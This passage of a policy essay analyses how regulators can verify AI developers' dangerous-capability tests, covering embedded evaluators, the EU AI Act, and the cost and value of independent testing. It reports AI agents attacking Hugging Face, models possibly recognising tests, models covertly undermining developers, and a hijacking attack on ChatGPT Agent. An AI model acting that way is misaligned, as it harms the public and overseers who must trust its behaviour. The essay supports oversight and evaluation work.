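This review was more useful than most because it took place while OpenAI was still working on the test. If the gpt-oss reviewers thought the elicitation looked weak, OpenAI could run a stronger version, whereas someone who reads a finished report can only object.

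But the reviewers could not verify how much danger the stronger version still missed unless someone trained the model in another way. The recommendations that OpenAI rejected may have been bad ideas, but reading run records can't show whether they were. The reviewers also depended on OpenAI for the records, so they couldn't be sure they had seen every run.

OpenAI's reasons are good reasons not to expect a small nonprofit to do the work on its own computers. They are weaker reasons to have no independent test at all, because a developer can lend outsiders computing power, as OpenAI later did for the Hugging Face investigators. Expertise is harder to lend, but a government institute could hire experts.

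OpenAI also uses a looser arrangement, in which subject experts try out a model themselves. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it gave a panel of experts a version that answers any request, however harmful. The experts wrote their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model's advice would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. They controlled the prompts and the scores, while OpenAI chose the panel and decided how much weight to give the experts' assessments. An expert may find help that a fixed set of questions would miss, but can only estimate what a novice would do with it.

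OpenAI has kept control of publication in all these arrangements. The contract excerpts it released require testers to get its written approval before publishing anything. They also define the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential, including any work a tester produced with it. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that no payment depends on the results. But a regulator that reads only the published reports can't tell whether OpenAI has blocked any others.

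### Tests that a regulator designs and a developer runs

If a developer refuses to let its model's weights leave its own systems, or a regulator lacks the computers to run a large model, the regulator can write the test and have the developer run it.

This works only if the developer doesn't know the tasks in advance. The regulator should therefore wait until the developer has committed to a model version, then send the tasks one at a time from its own server. The developer's computers still process every prompt, so the regulator should assume the developer could have copied the tasks. If the regulator has 2,000 tasks and uses 400 in each test, it can test five models before repeating any.

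The test tasks would stay usable for longer if the developer promised not to store them. OpenAI has offered some outside testers zero data retention, which means it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Under this arrangement, the regulator has to keep the run records itself, because nobody else will have them.

The regulator can address some of the remaining doubts by sending a witness to the developer. The witness checks the identifier of the model's weights, watches the staff start the test and takes a copy of the records as the computers produce them. This makes it hard to substitute a weaker model, delete a bad run or run the test five times and submit the lowest score. It helps much less with elicitation, because a witness can see that the tools are basic but can't improve them.

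The regulator can address that by asking for extra runs. In the invented hacking example, rescoring raised the result to 60 successes out of 400. Suppose the records show that 90 of the failed attempts stopped because the model ran out of tokens. The regulator asks the developer to repeat those 90 tasks with five times the token budget, and the model solves 30 of them. That raises the total to 90 out of 400, or 22.5%, which is above the 20% threshold.

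That figure is slightly too high, because the model got a second chance at all 90 tasks and may have solved some of them by luck. The developer should also rerun the 90 tasks with the old budget. If the model solves 4 that way, the larger budget accounts for only 26 of the 30 new successes, and the best estimate is 86 out of 400, or 21.5%. The two reruns take 180 new attempts, fewer than half as many as the original test.

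The estimate is still well below the 27% the model reached in an independent test with better tools. The regulator could ask for better tools too, but it would have to know which ones, and the developer's engineers would have to make a real effort to use them well. Extra runs therefore work best for faults that show up in the records, such as too small a budget, and work poorly for methods nobody has tried.

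### METR's report on four developers

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR used developers' private information and ran its own tests. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside AI companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The answer depends partly on the models and partly on how closely each company watches them, so neither model tests nor company documents would have been enough alone.

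METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with their participation, covering February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. Each also supplied private information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its research was progressing. METR tested the models, wrote a private report for each company, asked the companies which private facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

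The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, under which some of its reports needed company approval.

METR also disclosed several terms that favoured the companies. A company could leave at any time before it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not have told anyone. Companies could also redact or anonymize any private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement.

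If companies can withdraw without readers being told, a report can leave out unfavorable companies just as a developer can leave out unfavorable test runs. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst findings had left, readers would still have seen a report on four companies. Nothing suggests that this happened, but under the terms, readers would not have known if it had. METR could remove the doubt next time by publishing the list of participants before the work starts.

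The terms also affected what METR chose to say. METR depends on good relations with the companies and reports that this made it slower to object to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a regulator might find those especially useful. METR stands by its conclusions and says the companies redacted nothing else that was important to those conclusions. A regulator with legal powers would not need to make most of these concessions, because the companies could not withdraw.

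### Evaluators inside the companies

METR did most of this work from outside. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the heads of several AI companies promised to bring evaluators inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

A good argument for this is that outsiders have usually tested nearly finished models shortly before release, which is too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a powerful model internally long before selling it. The danger depends partly on what the company monitors and how it responds to warnings, which can't be learned by testing the finished model.

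*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that these assessments be continuous and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Under its proposal, the assessments would cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and whether the models follow their developers' intentions.

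More than 100 people signed an open letter that lists the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). There are five:

- The evaluator has full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer, and no pay that depends on its findings.
- The developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
- The evaluator can speak directly to the developer's board and publish its methods, evidence and terms of access, with only limited and temporary redactions.
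- The developer can't punish the evaluator for unflattering findings by suing it or cutting off its funding.
- The evaluator gets the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI announced its first four agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

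| Assessor | Subject | Time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and records; employees whom OpenAI has authorized | Two reports, after redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
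| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's checks may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during the run, run records and monitoring records | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, many transcripts and safety documents | One report, covering released models only, after redactions |

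(In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets.) OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce will mostly review OpenAI's tests and reanalyze their transcripts, though it may run some tests of its own. METR can search the records of a training run and then carry out its own elicitation experiments on the saved models. If it notices something odd in a transcript, it can try to reproduce the behaviour, which a regulator with only the transcript could not do. Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this closely resembles contract work, and a regulator shouldn't count it as an outside check.

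Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim is about real use, so a model's ability to recognize a test should matter less for that claim.

However, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical obstacles, security risks or intellectual property, but not simply because it is unfavourable. This rule is better than letting OpenAI withhold whatever it likes, but OpenAI could still get a favourable result by limiting what Apollo investigates, as the prosecutor did in the earlier example.

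The rules on talking to employees are also restrictive. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its working conditions an essential part of the agreement. It also helps regulators, who can use the gaps marked in a report to decide where to ask questions.

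Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

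The most awkward term bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. The risks from such models are one of the main reasons to embed evaluators. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings, so someone outside the testing team will know about any problem, but a regulator that relies on the public report will not learn of it.

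### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the open letter calling for employee-level access two months earlier. Transluce describes the pilot as a first step and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. But if OpenAI had offered less access, Transluce could probably only have declined to take part.

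Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, is more critical. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that only two of the assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with staff matter because employees can tell outside researchers what they are missing. For example, an assessor who doesn't know that a monitoring system exists won't ask for its records.

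OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

METR had asked for more as well, proposing in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes, in a footnote to its announcement, that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but OpenAI wrote the footnote itself.

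OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

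OpenAI may be right that it is sharing more than before, but Altman promised employee-like access, and an employee doesn't need the company's permission before a substantive conversation with most colleagues. The agreements are still worth having, because METR and Apollo can examine a model's training, which outsiders have rarely been able to do. If they report no problems, a regulator should read the list of refused requests before the conclusions.

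### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic, by contrast, promises its evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to observe training and speak to staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But the first embedded evaluator it chose, the consulting firm Accenture, is also a business partner. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead that work.

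This arrangement conflicts with the AI Evaluator Forum's first condition, which rules out other significant business with the developer. It also resembles the ordinary audit system in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their auditors. Nobody has shown, however, that Accenture would hide a bad result. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. Such a nonprofit, given the access that Anthropic promises, would avoid both problems.

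Even an independent assessor with full access needs something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing has come too early, because companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good scores on a company's alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on them.

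Apollo's four claims are a partial answer, since each is specific enough to be wrong. A single well-documented sabotage attempt during internal use would refute the claim that models have made none. Confirming the claim is much harder, because Apollo would have to know that it had seen all the relevant records and would have recognized an attempt. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. None of the evaluators can stop a company from training or using a model.

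### What the law can compel

All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent, but the European Union can demand some evidence without it. Two articles of its AI Act roughly match the two kinds of check, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission require the developer of a general-purpose AI model to hand over the documentation that the Act makes it keep, along with any further information needed to check that it is obeying the law. These materials could include run records, which a regulator could then reanalyze.

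Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The office can do this if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

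For ordinary compliance checks, then, the law puts documents first. This works well for wrong totals and bad grading, which a regulator can easily find in the records. It could work less well for elicitation, because a developer can hand over complete and truthful records of a weak test. The AI Office should ask whether it could use the records to tell a weak model from a strong one that was poorly elicited, even if a lawyer might consider complete records sufficient. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to use state-of-the-art evaluation methods, so very weak elicitation might itself break the law.

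Investigating systemic risk is a quicker route, because the office doesn't have to show first that the documents are insufficient. It is also more flexible than the EU's power to order new food safety studies. However, having the right to test a model doesn't mean the office has people who can test it well. The Act also mainly applies to models on the European market, so it may not cover one that a developer uses only internally.

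Illinois will require AI developers to undergo audits from 2028. An audit can mean anything from reading a safety report to running new tests, so its value will depend on what the auditor has to do. If a developer can choose and pay its own auditor, the state should also have someone repeat a random sample of the auditor's work, as was done in Gujarat.

Elsewhere in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the AI industry. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such proceedings can force a company to produce documents and testimony, but they usually come after the harm and are a slow way to find out whether a new model is safe to release.

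The American and British government institutes test AI systems under voluntary agreements, which can give outsiders very good access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent and took control in about half its attempts.

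TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. It had access to internal policy documents and versions of the models with some protections removed, and it met with the company weekly. This account comes from OpenAI, which had reason to present the work as a success, but the flaws were specific and the company acted on them.

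A regulator that relied only on legal orders might get less help than a voluntary agreement provides, since a developer can comply with an order and still be slow to explain how its model works. But OpenAI can legally end such an agreement or offer less access to its next model. The European Commission could then still demand the documents and, if necessary, the model.

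## When an independent test is worth its cost

An independent test is worth running if its benefits outweigh the expense, delay and security risk. The benefits are the expected loss it avoids by changing the regulator's decisions, plus any misconduct it deters. A test that can't change those decisions or deter misconduct isn't worth running, however good its methods are.

### What a test result is worth

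Decision theorists call the loss avoided through better decisions the expected value of sample information:

value of the test = lowest expected loss without the test − average lowest expected loss after seeing the result

To calculate the last term, the regulator works out its best decision for each possible result, then weights the expected losses by how likely each result is.

In an invented example, a regulator has reanalyzed a developer's records and thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is over the threshold. Releasing a model that is over the threshold without safeguards would cost the public $500 million on average. Adding safeguards would cost $100 million in lost sales and delayed benefits if the model is under the threshold, and counts as no loss if it is over.

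Without a test, releasing the model has an expected loss of $50 million (10% of $500 million), and requiring safeguards has an expected loss of $90 million (90% of $100 million). The regulator should therefore release it.

The regulator could add a test that catches 80% of the models over the threshold and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 models like this one, the test would flag 80 of the 100 over the threshold and 45 of the other 900. The regulator would require safeguards for those 125 models and release the rest. The 20 dangerous models that the test missed would cost $10 billion, and the 45 sets of needless safeguards would cost $4.5 billion. The average cost per model would fall from $50 million to $14.5 million, so the test is worth up to $35.5 million. Even a perfect test would be worth only $50 million.

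If weak elicitation lowers the detection rate to 30%, the test misses 70 dangerous models instead of 20. The expected loss rises to $39.5 million, and the value of the test falls to $10.5 million. A regulator that pays for access to a model but makes little effort to draw out its abilities therefore loses most of the test's value.

The detection rate must also be the rate for dangerous models that passed the developer's own test. If those models passed because they recognized that they were being tested, they may pass the regulator's test too. The regulator can only estimate this rate, because it has no set of models known to be dangerous.

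### Near the threshold and far from it

With these losses, the regulator should require safeguards whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold is above one in six. At exactly one in six, either decision has an expected loss of about $83 million. A test has value only if its result could change the regulator's decision.

If the chance before the test is 1%, a positive result raises it only to about 14%. The regulator would still release the model, so the test is worth nothing. The table shows the test's value for other starting chances.

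| Chance of being over the threshold | Best decision without a test | Value if the test catches 80% | Value if it catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | $0 | $0 |
| 5% | Release | $15.3 million | $2.8 million |
| 10% | Release | $35.5 million | $10.5 million |
| 16.7% | Either | $62.5 million | $20.8 million |
| 30% | Safeguards | $36.5 million | $0 |
| 50% | Safeguards | $0 | $0 |

The test is most valuable when the regulator is undecided about whether to keep the safeguards. If the model initially has a 50% chance of being dangerous, a negative result would still leave a 17% chance, so the regulator would keep them anyway. The weaker test stops being useful at a lower initial probability. Even at 30%, a negative result from it isn't reassuring enough to justify removing the safeguards.

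A more accurate test can still be useful when the chance of danger before testing is 1%. If the test wrongly flagged only 1% of the safer models instead of 5%, a positive result would raise the estimated chance of danger to about 45%, and the test would be worth about $3 million.

A model's distance from the threshold in percentage points can be misleading. In the earlier hacking example, the threshold was 20%, and the regulator expected better elicitation to add 8 points to a score, with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose a developer reports a score of 5% on the 400 tasks. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the model has about a 9% chance of being over the threshold even though its reported score is 15 points below it, and the 80% test is worth about $30 million.

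The same method gives the model that scored 15% after rescoring about a 70% chance of being over the threshold. The regulator should require safeguards for that model immediately, because a negative result from the test with 80% sensitivity would still leave that chance at about one in three. If the developer disagrees, it has good reason to pay for a more sensitive test.

### When people disagree about the losses

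Nobody has a reliable estimate of the amount set here at $500 million, and one official definition of catastrophe might start at twice that. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress, which would reserve government action for imminent risks of a disaster that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

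Doubling the assumed loss can reverse the decision to test. For the model with a 1% chance of being over the threshold, the test that catches 80% is worth nothing if the loss is $500 million, about $3 million if it is $1 billion, and about $74 million if it is $10 billion.

If the loss from a dangerous model would be $1 trillion, the test is again worth nothing, because the regulator would require the $100 million safeguards whatever the result. Even a negative result would leave a 0.2% chance of danger, or an expected loss of about $2.1 billion. It would justify releasing the model without the safeguards only if the test caught more than 99% of dangerous models. There is no good evidence that any current test of dangerous capabilities does so.

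Two people who agree on every test score can therefore disagree about whether another test would help. A regulator should publish the losses it assumes and the range of losses that would lead to the same decision. In this example, the test has some value if the loss is between about $620 million and $47 billion.

Averages are also a poor guide to harms that a society couldn't recover from. An insurer can rely on averages because many small premiums cover an occasional large loss, but later safe releases can't undo permanent damage from an earlier one. For such harms, regulators would do better to require strong safeguards unless the developer can show they aren't needed. The calculation can still help compare tests, because if two tests wrongly flag the same share of safe models, the one that catches more dangerous models is at least as valuable, whatever loss is assumed.

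A delay costs the developer sales, but the public may bear most of the harm from a bad release. Kalkar and colleagues cite an economic argument that companies doing risky work know the most about its risks but may invest too little in understanding them. If developers decide how much outside testing to buy, they will probably buy too little.

### Deterring weak elicitation

An independent test can also be useful before anyone runs it, because a developer that expects a thorough outside test has less reason to submit a weak one of its own. AISI has argued that evaluations are a critical part of giving developers an incentive to do their best on safety.

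If a developer gains G by deliberately under-eliciting its model, perhaps by avoiding safeguards, a penalty deters it when

test probability × detection rate × penalty ≥ G

If the gain is $50 million, the detection rate is 80% and the penalty is $300 million, the regulator has to test about 21% of submissions to deter the developer, since 50 / (0.8 × 300) is about 0.21. This happens to be close to the 20% of readings that inspectors repeated in Gujarat. If the detection rate falls to 30%, the regulator has to test 56%. If the detection rate is 80% but the penalty is only $50 million, even testing every submission would not deter the developer.

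The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which is $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. Proving that a developer deserves such a fine is harder, because an outside checker may get a higher score by finding a better way to elicit the model's capabilities, and the test wrongly flags some models. If the regulator can prove deliberate under-elicitation in only half the cases it detects, the effective detection rate falls to 40%, and the required share of tests doubles to about 42%.

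The developer also mustn't know which submissions the regulator will test. The regulator should draw them at random after they arrive, ideally in public, so that nobody can accuse it of singling out one company.

None of this deters honest omissions, because a team that never thought of a better prompt didn't choose to leave it out. The regulator could fine developers for any large gap, even an honest one, which would encourage them to look harder for better methods. But it would also punish careful teams for bad luck and make them reluctant to share records that might reveal a gap. For honest mistakes, the main benefit comes from running the test.

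Deterrence is also weak when testing is voluntary. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies give evaluators access by choice, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". These evaluators can embarrass a developer but can't fine it, and they may lose access to its next model if they embarrass it. A regulator that can't impose large fines could instead threaten to test each of a developer's next few models before release. The resulting delays could cost the developer as much as a fine.

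### What a test costs

Published prices mostly cover computing, which is often the cheapest part of a test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's website, reports that comparing nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, or less than $2 for each of 21,730 attempts. Running everything eight times to measure how reliably the agents succeed would cost about $320,000. One PaperBench evaluation, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine learning papers, costs about $9,500.

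Spending more doesn't always produce a higher score. On a benchmark of web browsing tasks, one combination of model and harness scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171. A regulator therefore can't use a developer's computing bill to judge the strength of its elicitation.

Longer tasks cost more to test. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. Its earlier figure of $10 for an average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens implies a price of at least $200 per billion tokens. A test with 400 attempts of a billion tokens each would therefore cost at least $80,000. That is a lot for a university, but little compared with the $35.5 million the test was worth in the example.

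Evaluators can save some of this money by stopping tests early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a software tool that ends a test when the estimated score is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned attempts by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. The reduction would be smaller for a test with fewer planned attempts. The tool also requires more data before stopping when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because one rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

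A regulator could stop testing once more attempts are unlikely to change its decision. If the threshold is 20% and the model has solved 35 of the first 100 tasks in a random order, the 95% interval is about 26% to 44%, so there is little reason to run the other 300. A regulator that checks the score repeatedly needs a somewhat stricter rule, because each check adds another chance of error. Regulators should be much slower to stop after a low score, because even a precise estimate may be too low if elicitation was weak.

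Good new test tasks can cost far more than the computing needed to run them. A company asked EquiStamp, an outside evaluator, to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark. In the new version, models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. The evaluator would also have to keep the flaws secret, because a thief could use them in real attacks.

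Staff time can cost nearly as much. Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years. The developer also has to provide staff to arrange access and answer questions.

The cost of delaying a release is harder to estimate. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. This arrangement causes little delay, but it weakens the tests and therefore makes them less valuable.

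Outside access may also create security risks, such as model theft or an agent escaping from a test. The table adds up these costs for a hypothetical hacking test. The prices for computing and software flaws are based on published figures, but the amounts for salaries, delay and security risk are guesses.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 400 tasks, ten attempts at each, $10 per attempt | $0.04 million |
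| Unpublished software flaws | 20 at $75,000 each | $1.5 million |
| Staff | Two person-years at $400,000 each | $0.8 million |
| Delay | Two weeks at $5 million a week | $10 million |
| Security | An extra 0.1% chance of a $1 billion theft or accident | $1 million |
| Total | | $13.3 million |

For the model with a 10% chance of being over the threshold, the test is worth $35.5 million if it catches 80% of dangerous models, which is more than it costs, but only $10.5 million if it catches 30%, which is less than it costs. With 80% detection, the test is worth its cost at any starting chance between about 5% and 42%.

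Three quarters of the cost comes from the delay. If the outside checker could start while the developer was still running its own tests, the release wouldn't have to wait and the total would fall to $3.3 million. Even the weaker test would then be worthwhile at a 10% starting chance. The checker would still need to confirm that the final version hadn't changed much.

Excluding delay and security risk, each test costs the regulator about $2.3 million. CAISI's $10 million budget for fiscal 2026 would pay for about four such tests if CAISI did nothing else. NIST (2026) proposes increasing CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. According to FedScoop, a House bill would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million.

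Britain's institute has more to spend. DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, has budgeted £60 million a year for it until 2029/30. According to the department's annual report, the institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models over several years. It also does research and builds software for other evaluators, so dividing its budget by the number of models wouldn't give the price of a test.

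### Testing some submissions or all of them

The Frontier Model Forum thinks the depth of outside checks should depend partly on how close a model is to a threshold. For models far below it, confirming selected parts of the developer's work may be enough. For models near or above it, the Forum suggests adding tests that use independent methods. It points out that full replication takes a lot of time and computing power, and that some developers' techniques may be too sensitive to share. OpenAI made a similar argument when it asked experts to review its gpt-oss experiments instead of repeating them.

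This approach matches the calculation above, since a test is most valuable when the decision is close. But the Forum is an industry body, and its approach leaves a serious gap if the developer's own score determines how close the model is to the threshold. In the hacking example, the developer reported 12% against a threshold of 20%, while a better test gave 27%. Weak elicitation makes a model look safe and makes an outside test look unnecessary. A regulator that uses this approach should judge how close the model is using something the developer doesn't control, such as a short test of its own or the results of similar models.

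Testing every submission independently would close the gap. It would also treat companies equally and give evaluators steady work, which would keep staff and tasks ready for the next model. Some recent proposals go part of the way. Kalkar and colleagues describe the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an independent verification organization, a licensed expert body that checks AI systems against set criteria. These assessments might not cover every model, since a company can release several in six months.

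Brundage and colleagues also want every frontier developer to undergo some outside auditing, with deeper audits for the companies closest to the state of the art. They recommend periodic audits of the whole company, continuous automated monitoring, and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, rather than a new test of every claim. They think auditors should be able to choose their own measures instead of only checking those the company selected, which would let an auditor run an independent test where the developer's test looked weak.

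Kalkar and colleagues say that not every AI tool needs independent verification. They propose that lawmakers set the criteria, including how severe and reversible the harm could be, how much the system does on its own, and whether existing oversight is good enough. They also consider how people will use a model, since the same model may need an outside evaluation for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

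The best choice depends heavily on how many good tests the regulator can run. Suppose it receives 12 submissions a year, each with a 10% chance of being over the threshold, and has staff for either four thorough tests or 12 quick ones. Before costs, the four thorough tests are worth $142 million if they catch 80% of dangerous models, and the 12 quick ones are worth $126 million if they catch 30%. The difference is small, but it grows if the regulator can use reanalysis to find the models closest to the decision line and test those. Four thorough tests on models with a one in six chance of being over the threshold are worth $250 million.

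Either plan would deter deliberate under-elicitation in the earlier example. With a $300 million penalty, a developer's expected fine would be $80 million if the regulator ran four thorough tests chosen at random, or $90 million if it ran 12 quick ones. Both fines exceed the $50 million gain. But if the regulator chose its four tests only by the developers' reported scores, a developer could avoid the fine by reporting a very low score.

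In this example, a regulator with the money and staff for 12 thorough tests should run them all, because each is worth $35.5 million and costs $13.3 million. The strongest practical objection to universal testing is therefore a shortage of evaluators. A law that required more tests without paying for more evaluators could leave evaluators with even less time per model.

### Reanalyse every submission and test some of them

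A regulator could combine the two approaches by reanalyzing every submission, then testing a random share of them and any that meet criteria the regulator set in advance. Reanalysis comes first because it is fairly cheap and can help show which submissions warrant a test. It may find that one model has a 1% chance of being over the threshold, which is too low to justify the test in the example, and that another has a 60% chance, which is high enough to justify safeguards without a test.

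Some possible triggers follow. The percentages in the first row come from the invented test, so a real regulator would need its own.

| Trigger | Why the records can't settle the question | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a 5% to 42% chance of being over the threshold | A new result could change the decision | The abilities that the threshold covers |
| Scores still rise with the token budget, or tools often failed | The reported score is only a lower bound | The same tasks with more tokens or better tools |
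| The verdict depends on how the regulator counts cheating | Several scoring rules are defensible | New attempts with the loophole closed |
| Records are missing or altered | The reported total may be wrong | The developer's test again, then new tasks |
| The developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards substantially | The records describe an older system | The abilities most likely to have changed |
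| A serious incident, credible complaint or conflicting outside result | The developer's test may have missed a danger | The behaviour in question |

Conflicting results shouldn't be the only trigger for an independent test, as they nearly are for the EU's food safety studies. Developers will learn the triggers and may try to avoid them. For example, a company could stop recording how many tokens each attempt used so the regulator couldn't see a rising score. The regulator should treat missing token counts as a trigger too.

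Whoever pays for the triggered tests must not be able to block them. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that AI companies pay into, with a protected reserve for replication, retesting and incident response. Documented triggers would release the money, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto the work. They cite the fees that American drug companies have paid towards the FDA's reviews since 1992. They also propose that an oversight body recheck some of the evaluators' work, selecting a mix of random cases, high-stakes cases and cases that prompted credible complaints.

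If the regulator received 12 submissions a year, three might meet a trigger. It could then randomly choose two of the other nine for testing, or 22%, just over the 21% needed for deterrence. If each reanalysis cost $200,000, the regulator would spend about $14 million a year on 12 reanalyses and five tests. That is more than CAISI's budget for 2026 but half of what NIST plans for 2027. It would cover only one type of danger.

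If the three triggered models each have a 10% chance of being over the threshold, testing them is worth $106.5 million and costs $40 million, including delay and security risk. If the other nine models each have a 1% chance of being over the threshold, testing two of them at random costs nearly $27 million and does not improve decisions.

Random tests could still pay for themselves through deterrence. Without them, a developer might under-elicit a model that has a 10% chance of causing a $500 million loss. Preventing one such submission a year would save $50 million on average. If the available penalties are too small to deter anyone, the regulator should run fewer random tests and spend the money on triggered ones.

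The regulator can also make the random tests cheaper by letting the developer release the model during testing. A fine deters a developer just as well if it comes a month after release, and avoiding the delay would save $20 million on the two tests. Allowing release before the tests finish would be a bad idea if the developer intends to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

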